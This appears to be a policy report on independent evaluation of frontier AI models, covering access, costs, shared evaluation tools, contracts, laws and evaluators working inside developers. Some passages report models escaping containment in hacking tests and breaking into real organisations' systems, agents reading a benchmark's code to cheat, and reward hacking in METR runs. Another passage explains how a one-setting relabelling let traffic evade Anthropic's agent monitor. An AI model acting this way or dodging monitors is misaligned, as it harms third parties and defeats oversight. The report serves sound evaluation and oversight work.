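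In the meantime, a simpler arrangement is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops, as companies' advisers do when they examine confidential papers before a merger. This protects the developer's secrets well but does little to protect the evaluator's, because the questions still run on the developer's machines.

### Does access matter more than tools?

Good software alone clearly isn't enough to test some claims. An evaluator can download a good harness for free, but only the developer can supply a helpful-only version or the reasoning traces of a closed model. If Apollo had tested GPT-5.5 with excellent software but no traces, it could have reported a nearly perfect result without knowing how often the model's reasoning described the task as a possible test. Better software also would not have solved the UK institute's problem with the wrong safeguard configuration.

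Evaluators can do some work, however, without special access from the developer. ARC Prize greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score by switching to a harness with memory features that any paying customer can use. Evaluators who compare released models, as Epoch AI does, can also do most of their work as ordinary customers.

Evaluators also need tools to make use of the access they get. Someone had to grade GPT-5.5's traces for signs of suspicion, and the 52% depends on where they drew the line between slight and moderate signs. If the developer's software did the grading, the developer would be deciding what counted as suspicion. Charnock and colleagues similarly point out that extra documents are of little use to an evaluator without time to read them.

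Access is therefore the more urgent need for an evaluator that already has a competent harness and wants to report that an unreleased model lacks a dangerous ability or isn't hiding one. But a developer can withdraw access between one model and the next. The evaluator still keeps its tasks, scorer and old transcripts, and can use them on the new model as soon as it is on sale.

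## Can each evaluator afford its own tools, or must they share?

An evaluator that keeps its tasks and scorers ready for the next model has to pay for them even between tests. Davis's two costed audits showed in 1968 that a program is worth writing only if it saves its owner enough work. AI evaluators also pay for every token the model reads or writes, and they have to stop the model from doing damage during the test.

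### What one test costs

Tests that only ask questions are cheap to run. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a shared format and public store for test results, assumes that a typical test has 1,000 questions and uses about 120,000 tokens before grading. An agent uses far more, because the harness sends the model the growing history at every step. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where agents converted neuroscience data for reuse, a typical attempt at one task in Claude Code used about 12 million tokens, as many as 100 question tests of that size.

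Runs in Codex used about 25 million tokens on the same tasks, but the harness was probably not the main reason for the difference. In Terminus, a harness made by neither developer, Anthropic's model again used about 12 million tokens and OpenAI's used about 21 million.

*EarlyEval* (2026) collected measured costs for three leading models. One pass through SWE-bench Verified cost several hundred dollars, and one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, whose software tasks include images, cost over $2,200 with the most expensive model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, puts the cost of one pass through GAIA, a test of general assistants, at $2,829. In an experiment it reports, the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. An evaluator that runs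 both its own harness and the developer's could therefore pay much more for one than for the other.

*Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test of agents that help with everyday tasks, estimates that about 1,000 runs cost $50 to $500 per model, depending on the model's price. But at the prices it lists, output alone would cost $700 and $750 for the two most expensive models. Developing a test costs extra. *Proof of Time* (2026) puts the computing cost of developing one benchmark, on judging scientific ideas, at $11,364.

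Most of these figures cover a single run of a test. According to daily.dev's summary of *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, repeating a test often enough for credible statistics multiplies the cost by eight or more, which would bring the GAIA figure to about $22,600. Researchers can make a question-and-answer test 100 to 200 times smaller and still rank models in the same order, but they can make agent tests only 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

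A government institute can afford these sums. Even the American centre, with $10 million a year, could easily have paid the $40,000 that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost. That would be a serious expense for a small non-profit, only $10,000 less than Arcadia Impact requested for the public collection of Inspect tests.

Paying people may well cost evaluators more than computing. In 2024 the AI Security Institute expected its quickest automated tests to take a few days to run, and one to two weeks including checks and a report. Its most intensive tests, in which experts try to draw out dangerous abilities, could take several weeks. It also thought that studies of how much a model helps people would take too long to carry out for every subject.

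Timing skilled people on long tasks is expensive too. Suppose an evaluator pays three experts $100 an hour to attempt each of the 26 long tasks whose completion times METR had only estimated. The total would be $62,400 even if every task took eight hours, the minimum for this group. A single 100-hour task would cost $30,000, more than a full set of model runs on many benchmarks.

### Building once, maintaining every year

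The cost of testing one model has three parts:

cost per model = B/(yn) + U/n + R

B is the cost of building the tools, U is the yearly cost of maintaining them, R is the cost of testing one model, n is the number of models tested each year, and y is the number of years the tools last.

In an invented example, an evaluator spends $600,000 building its tools and $300,000 a year maintaining them. It tests 10 models a year, at a running cost of $20,000 per model. If it stopped after one year, each test would have cost $110,000 in total. Over five years the average falls to $62,000, because the building cost is spread over 50 models, at $12,000 each. Maintenance still costs $30,000 per model, however long the tools last.

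Evaluators have to keep maintaining their tools because developers change their services and models become too capable for the existing tasks. METR added 73 tasks in January 2026, but by May it could no longer measure the longest time horizons reliably. An evaluator that stopped maintaining its tools after a year would save money, but its tests would soon be of little use for evaluating new models.

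Sharing tools reduces what each evaluator spends on building and maintaining them. If a second evaluator also tested 10 models a year and paid half of both costs, each would spend $41,000 per model. The $20,000 for the runs would stay the same unless they also shared results. *Every Eval Ever* has gathered about 230,000 results, each for one model on one benchmark. It estimates that reproducing them all would take about 44 billion tokens under its assumptions, which it calls a vast underestimate. But an evaluator that reuses someone else's result saves money by skipping its own check.

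### Whoever runs the test has to contain the model

In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that models had acted outside the limits of a hacking test. OpenAI was running its own test with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

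Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

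The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own environment and allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents acted against real people or organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. AISI says that no model escaped its sandbox. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of the security alert and found no resulting harm.

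A developer, a contractor and an independent evaluator had each run one of these environments, so the incidents give little reason to think any one kind of owner is safer. Hacking tests are unusually risky because they reward persistence and developers often turn off safeguards for them. A harness used only for science questions needs much less protection.

All three bodies tightened their controls. OpenAI introduced more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious cases, some on government websites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off live web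 access for its internal evaluations.

These controls can weaken a test. If AISI cut off the internet completely, a model might fail because it couldn't download an ordinary tool, and the result would understate what an attacker could do with the model. AISI therefore wants finer network controls that keep its tests realistic. Such controls are harder to build than a sealed sandbox, and someone has to check them whenever a test changes.

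Investigating an incident can also take a great deal of work. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by an initial scan. The wider search found no other case as serious. Few evaluators could pay for a search that large, and an evaluator that hadn't kept its transcripts couldn't search them at all.

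All three bodies also turned to METR for an outside review. METR investigated the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and Anthropic and AISI each planned a review with METR. METR's experience makes it a sensible choice, but if it tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, it could do so in all three reviews.

The incidents also changed the terms for evaluators using their own tools. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and when it resumed them, it asked every organisation testing those models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the practices apply in full wherever partners use their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents.

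Partners must by default run hacking tests without internet access, check the isolation before each evaluation, state in every prompt what is off limits, and monitor the model's thinking and actions as it works. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test. The requirements are reasonable because a failed test environment can harm people who have no part in the test. But they also let the company under test decide how an outside evaluator has to run its equipment.

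Securing a hacking test takes skilled staff. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for a time, and few non-profits could do the same. An evaluator that can't secure such a test would do better to use a sandbox that a stronger institution maintains, even if it writes the tasks and scores the results itself.

### A shared tool spreads its faults

Besides saving money, sharing a tool means that more users can find its errors and that results are easier to compare. But a fault in a shared tool can affect every test that depends on it. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. Inspect lets the tested model grade its own answers by default, which could mislead every user who overlooked the setting.

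Suppose two evaluators look for a dangerous ability in the same model, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

Now suppose that half of each evaluator's misses come from a fault in a tool they share. There is a 10% chance that this fault hides the ability from both of them. In the other 90% of cases each still has to miss it about 11% of the time, to keep its total at 20%. The chance that both miss it is then

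0.10 + 0.90 × (0.111)² ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, nearly three times as high as with independent errors. A third evaluator would reduce the figure to 0.8% if all the errors were independent, but only to about 10% if all three used the shared tool. Adding evaluators can never bring it below 10%, because none of them can see past the common fault.

A shared tool is likely to get more checking than a private one, though. If the extra users brought the chance of a hidden common fault down from 10% to 2.8%, and everything else stayed the same, both evaluators would miss the ability 4% of the time, the same as with separate tools. Each evaluator alone would miss it about 14% of the time instead of 20%. So sharing a well-tested tool can be safer than keeping two poor ones.

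Two evaluators with separate tools can still make the same errors. They may copy the same public tasks, hire people with the same training, or use the same model to grade answers. The easiest way to lower this risk is for evaluators to share the parts whose faults are easy to notice, such as the program that displays logs, and write their own scorers and tasks.

### Models can learn about a public tool

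A developer can train its model on a public tool, deliberately or not, since the code and many transcripts are on the web. This does little harm if the evaluator only wants to know the most a model can do, because familiarity with the tool may help bring out a real ability. It matters more when comparing models, since one may have had more practice with the tool than another. It also matters when testing how a model behaves when nobody seems to be watching, because the model may recognise the tool's standard prompts as a test.

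During the OpenAI incident, some agents used their internet access to read the paper and public code for ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating but kept working because the published scorer also checked how an agent had reached its answer. OpenAI's own version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the extra work could not improve their scores.

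The agents' knowledge of the public scorer had therefore changed their behaviour, even though OpenAI had written a different scorer. A private scorer limits how well a model can tailor its answers, but it doesn't stop the model from guessing. Evaluators can reword the standard prompts and keep their tasks off the web, but they also have to stop the model from looking up the benchmark during the test.

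### Who designs the test and who runs it

Someone still has to operate a shared tool. Adan and colleagues' study of African evaluation projects distinguishes two kinds of authority. A team has design authority if it decides what to test, how to score it and what the results mean, and infrastructure authority if it controls the computing, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. Institutes can also divide design authority, with one writing tasks and another deciding what counts as harm and how to measure it.

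Only two of the twelve African projects earned their rating of high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for the computing in its speech recognition research. SAfriSenti, in South Africa, sorted tweets by sentiment using university computers and paid cloud services.

Other projects led the design but relied on outside resources. Uhura tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in six African languages using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI. IrokoBench combined support from five short-term sources. None of the support programmes that Adan and colleagues examined offered long-term access that renewed automatically, so a team that could afford to test this year's models might be unable to test next year's.

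Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so, as they acknowledge, resources and independence are linked partly by definition. They also treat a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's credits as only partly under it. This makes sense when the company is being tested, but a foundation can also decline to renew its support.

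To find out whether the pattern was peculiar to Africa, they examined three joint tests by national AI institutes in 2024 and 2025. The table shows what each institute did, out of the tests in which it had a recorded role:

| Institute | Ran models | Led | Led or added to the design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
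| Australia | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Every institute that led a test also ran models in it. In the 14 other recorded roles, institutes ran models only five times. Money alone doesn't explain the difference, since Canada's position was close to Kenya's. The two may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, which would be a sensible way to divide the work, but the published reports don't show whether they did. An institute with "no record" of running models may still have run some.

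The joint tests also revealed a weakness in shared scoring. In the 2025 test of AI agents, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, they disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff could judge the Kiswahili answers but had to use scoring instruments that the leading institutes had designed, and no Indian institute took part.

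Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of control caused the errors, but it gave the least control over the scorer to the people best able to notice its mistakes in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part, including its scoring. That would cost more than having one institute run everything, but participants could then repeat the test on their own.

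### When a developer buys the tool

A shared tool can also change owners. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo, a program for testing AI applications and searching them for security weaknesses. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo, who founded the company in 2024, add that the program will keep supporting models from many providers. They report that more than 350,000 developers have used it.

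Because OpenAI bought Promptfoo, an AI developer could now decide which faults Promptfoo's staff fix first, how soon they support a competitor's new model, and what the default tests look for. By contrast, Anthropic handed its tool Petri to Meridian Labs. OpenAI's purchase doesn't make Promptfoo's results wrong, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep a popular tool trustworthy.

According to the research firm Sacra, Promptfoo's open-source core carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and republish it, and the main tests run entirely on the user's own computer. If OpenAI neglected the program or slanted it, an evaluator could keep using the last version it trusted. However, the free version limits how many simulated attacks a user can run, so some users may depend on the paid service as well as the code.

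An evaluator that takes over the code also has to maintain it. In the invented example, maintenance would cost $300,000 a year, even though the program itself was free. Several evaluators could share this cost, but they would need to agree on who reviews changes and what happens when one of them stops paying.

Open code can also depend on closed services. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested hacking and defence agents in Inspect. When a conversation grew too long, Inspect first tried the model provider's own method of shortening it, called compaction, and wrote a summary itself only if that failed. It also relied on providers for cost figures and for caching, the temporary storage that makes repeated text cheaper. Part of the harness therefore ran on the model developer's computers, even though the developer didn't own Inspect. An evaluator could use Inspect's own summaries for every model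 instead, but some models might then perform below their full ability.

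## Do contracts, standards and laws let evaluators choose their own tools?

An evaluator needs the developer's permission to use its own tools on an unreleased model, and a contract usually sets the terms. In the contracts that developers and evaluators have described, the evaluator largely chooses the harness and tasks, but has much less say over how long it has access to the model and what it can publish afterwards.

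### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams "apply their own methods". OpenAI gives these teams early checkpoints and some of its own test results. When it thinks a test needs them, it also provides models with fewer safeguards, access to reasoning traces and a promise not to retain the test data. It offers every evaluator compensation, in money or free use of its models, whatever the findings.

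METR used this freedom when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It ran its own tasks in its own harness and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It also tried OpenAI's Codex harness, in which the model seemed to do much worse, with an estimated horizon of under an hour, though the tasks were not exactly the same. METR kept the figure from its own harness. It also judged that 14 of 385 runs involved reward hacking and counted them as failures, which cut the estimate by about an hour. METR mentions no objection from OpenAI to these choices in its report.

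METR had less control over the timetable. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR also relied on written assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify. OpenAI stated, for example, that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

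METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. The two organisations informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

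OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators that month. The terms require evaluators to get written approval before they publish, and to keep both the outputs of non-public models and the contract terms confidential. Non-public models include unreleased snapshots, so results from an early checkpoint could apparently stay confidential even after customers can use the finished model. An evaluator could repeat the tests on the released version and publish those results, but repeating them is much easier if it owns the harness.

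One of the extracts also bears on who owns tools written during the work. The evaluator can use its "Work Product" for non-commercial research, either because it keeps that right or because OpenAI licenses it back. OpenAI could license the work back only if it owned the rights. The extracts don't define "Work Product", so it isn't clear whether the term covers a new set of tasks or an improvement to a harness. An evaluator that wants to use the same tools on another company's model should have the contract exclude them from "Work Product".

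For some work, OpenAI asks evaluators to review its experiments rather than bring their own tools. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what an attacker could do. It asked outsiders to review the method and results instead of repeating the experiment, because few organisations outside the large developers have the necessary infrastructure. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. Reviewing was probably a better use of their time than a poor imitation of the experiment, but they had to work from the evidence OpenAI gave them.

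### A standard written by evaluators

In 2025 Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. It covers the evaluator's access, resources and freedom to analyse the results, as well as transparency about the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites AEF-1 on the familiar problems of developers limiting access to information and demanding results at very short notice.

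Ownership of the tools is not one of the four subjects. Freedom of analysis comes closest, since an evaluator that has to accept the developer's scorer can't decide for itself what counts as success. But an evaluator could borrow a harness and still have that freedom if it could inspect the code, change it and rescore the runs. Resources matter too, because an evaluator with its own harness needs time to connect it to a new model. METR had two days between the bug warning and the draft, which would leave little time for that if anything went wrong.

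A standard of this kind can't force a developer to agree to anything. An evaluator can turn down work that doesn't meet it, but the developer can then look for a less demanding evaluator.

### What the law requires

Public authorities don't depend on a developer's consent in the same way. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, run its own evaluation of a model. It can do so when the information it has obtained from the company isn't enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel.

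The Commission can request access for such an evaluation through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. It can fine a company that doesn't provide access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power over general-purpose models since August 2026.

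The "tools" in Article 92 are means of getting access to the model. The article doesn't oblige the Commission to use the company's harness, though a request for source code might well cover that harness. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The article leaves the details, including how the Commission selects and involves those experts, to implementing rules. Article 92 gives an evaluator such as METR no right of access unless the Commission appoints it.

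The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, puts a duty on the developer instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The word "conduct" suggests that reviewing the company's own results isn't enough. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator could conduct a test in the developer's harness. The Code also exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough, and companies that search early but can't find a qualified evaluator.

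American lawmakers have concentrated on who may evaluate. Several measures would license or recognise independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues compare the main ones as they stood in October 2026:

| Measure | Status | What developers have to do | What evaluators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | Competence and financial independence |
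| California SB 813 | Law | Nothing; evaluation is voluntary | Expertise, independence and "documented methods", to gain state recognition |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, setting up a pilot | Nothing; evaluation is voluntary | A place among up to five approved bodies, which apply the state's risk standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large developers undergo an assessment every six months | A licence through the Department of Commerce |
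| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft for Congress, June 2026 | Frontier models undergo an audit twice a year | A licence, mainly from CAISI |

As Kalkar and colleagues summarise them, neither federal proposal settles who supplies the test equipment. But under the FRONTIER AI Act, CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which could affect the choice of tools more than the text of the law. Evaluators could still choose their own tools if a standard required them to validate and disclose their methods. Prescribing a particular harness would make results easier to compare, but any faults in it would affect every licensed evaluator's results.

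The Illinois law already imposes a duty on developers, but it may not require them to let anyone test a model. Kalkar and colleagues associate its audits with assessments of catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues quote narrower wording, which requires an "independent audit of compliance" with the law's section on companies' safety frameworks. An auditor could probably do much of that by reading documents and interviewing staff. If so, the law would support confirmatory review without guaranteeing an independent test of what the model can do.

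Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act under it only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. With a threshold that high, a harness too weak to draw out a dangerous ability could leave the government without grounds to act.

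### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond these legal duties when they promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian) that six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio and Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

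OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour). According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run and the agreed access.

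Charnock and colleagues propose broader rights. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. That would include code, monitoring systems, sandboxes, interviews, meetings and internal messages. The company would grant further requests by default, give reasons for any refusal, and promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and take serious unresolved problems to the company's board.

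The best evidence for letting evaluators work inside a company comes from a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The system monitored only traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, and changing one setting relabelled the traffic so that it escaped monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that the system did not monitor calls to helper agents, a bug Anthropic fixed in less than a day.

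A harness run outside Anthropic would not have found either fault, because both were in the company's monitoring software, not in the model. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for METR to test remotely, but METR would have had to trust that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly. Apollo Research argues more generally that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

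Working inside a company also makes an evaluator more dependent on what the company records and hands over. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They had around 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, but they couldn't query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had to ask OpenAI how it had assembled the datasets, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. A financial auditor given a client's file has the same problem, so AS 1105 requires a check on completeness.

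Security rules can also restrict tools. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices and limits on copying material off site, which are sensible ways to protect a developer's secrets. But evaluators on a company laptop will probably need permission to install their own software, and if they can't take the transcripts away, they can't rescore them later with a better scorer. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers could label evaluators' traffic so that their attacks don't set off false alarms. The label would have to stay hidden from the monitor being tested, or the result might not hold for ordinary traffic.

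Evaluators can combine their own tools with the company's systems. METR had to test Anthropic's real monitor to find out whether it works, but an evaluator can still write the attacks and judge the results itself. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will use its own platform at OpenAI. OpenAI will give Apollo Research the tools and computing power it needs for independent testing, so Apollo's independence will depend more on whether it can inspect and change those tools. Evaluators can also supply tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints, which protects the developer's secrets but leaves the developer in control of the run.

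### Who decides what the public reads

The terms of publication have improved since the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, though not steadily:

| Work | What the developer can remove | What the evaluator can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Any non-public information, including conclusions about risk that depend on it | METR reported that OpenAI had this right |
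| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work | The significance of the redactions |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used the right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed |
| METR inside Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | Information in narrow categories set beforehand, with no veto over publication | Whether METR considers the redactions justified |
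| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are narrower than those METR described in its report three weeks later, though METR may have done that work under an earlier agreement. Anthropic said its redactions in that report removed information that could speed up other AI developers. The categories reported in October include model architectures, and a report on how fast AI is accelerating research may well need that kind of evidence. Redactions within even narrow categories could therefore hide a good deal from readers of such a report.

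METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public, even though Anthropic could redact the evidence behind the disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

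Apollo Research has accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An evaluator that can test employees' claims itself is in a much stronger position under this rule, because it doesn't need the company's confirmation.

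### Replacing goodwill with rules

Kalkar and colleagues think evaluation done inside companies, on the companies' terms, could make developers' priorities look like the natural purpose of the field. They want independent verification organisations to examine products in everyday use as well as the most advanced models, and they want outside bodies to settle disputes between these organisations and developers.

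Under their proposal, the evaluator would write a plan before testing, stating the question, the exact version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. That evidence could include any harness the developer applies to the model. An oversight body would check that the evaluator's requests were proportionate to the question and the risk. If the developer objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. Companies would pay into a common fund, and its administrator would choose the evaluator.

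This would give the evaluator the initial choice of tools, but not complete freedom. Other institutions would test evaluation methods and set standards for them, which seems right given how many faults researchers have found in outsiders' own benchmarks. The evaluator could still change its plan, even by rewriting its harness halfway through, but it would have to record and justify the change so that readers knew about it. It would also have to report exploratory findings separately from the tests it had specified in advance.

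The plan would also reduce the incentive to withhold access, because an evaluator could report insufficient evidence and nobody could count that as a pass. Each finding would apply only to the version and use the evaluator had examined, so a new version would need a new review. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between leading companies' releases at about two months. At that pace, evaluators would need tools they could rerun quickly.

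Most of the institutions in this plan don't exist yet or have no mandate to do the work. Until that changes, the voluntary agreements are the practical alternative, and testing under them has already found faults that an outside test would have missed. Apollo Research itself warns that evaluations inside companies "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

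### What an evaluator can insist on now

An evaluator can use its own harness, tasks and scorer on any model it can access as an ordinary customer, within the developer's terms of use. It still risks having its account suspended for running attacks. Charnock and colleagues cite proposals to formally protect good-faith testers.

An evaluator's main leverage over the developer of an unreleased model is refusing to sign the contract. A well-known body such as METR can use that leverage, because a developer that has publicly promised outside scrutiny needs evaluators whom people trust. A small evaluator that depends on the fee is less able to refuse. Either could reasonably ask to keep ownership of its tools, score the runs itself, repeat the tests after release and describe the limits on its work. Developers have already agreed in several contracts to let evaluators describe those limits, so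 an evaluator has good grounds for refusing a contract that bars it from disclosing the terms.

An evaluator can't insist on access to a model or on enough time to test it. The European Commission can demand access, and from 2028 the Illinois law will require the large developers it covers to hire an auditor. But neither that law nor the AI Act entitles a private evaluator to test the next model with a harness of its choice. An agreement that covers four months or a single training run gives the evaluator no claim to access afterwards.
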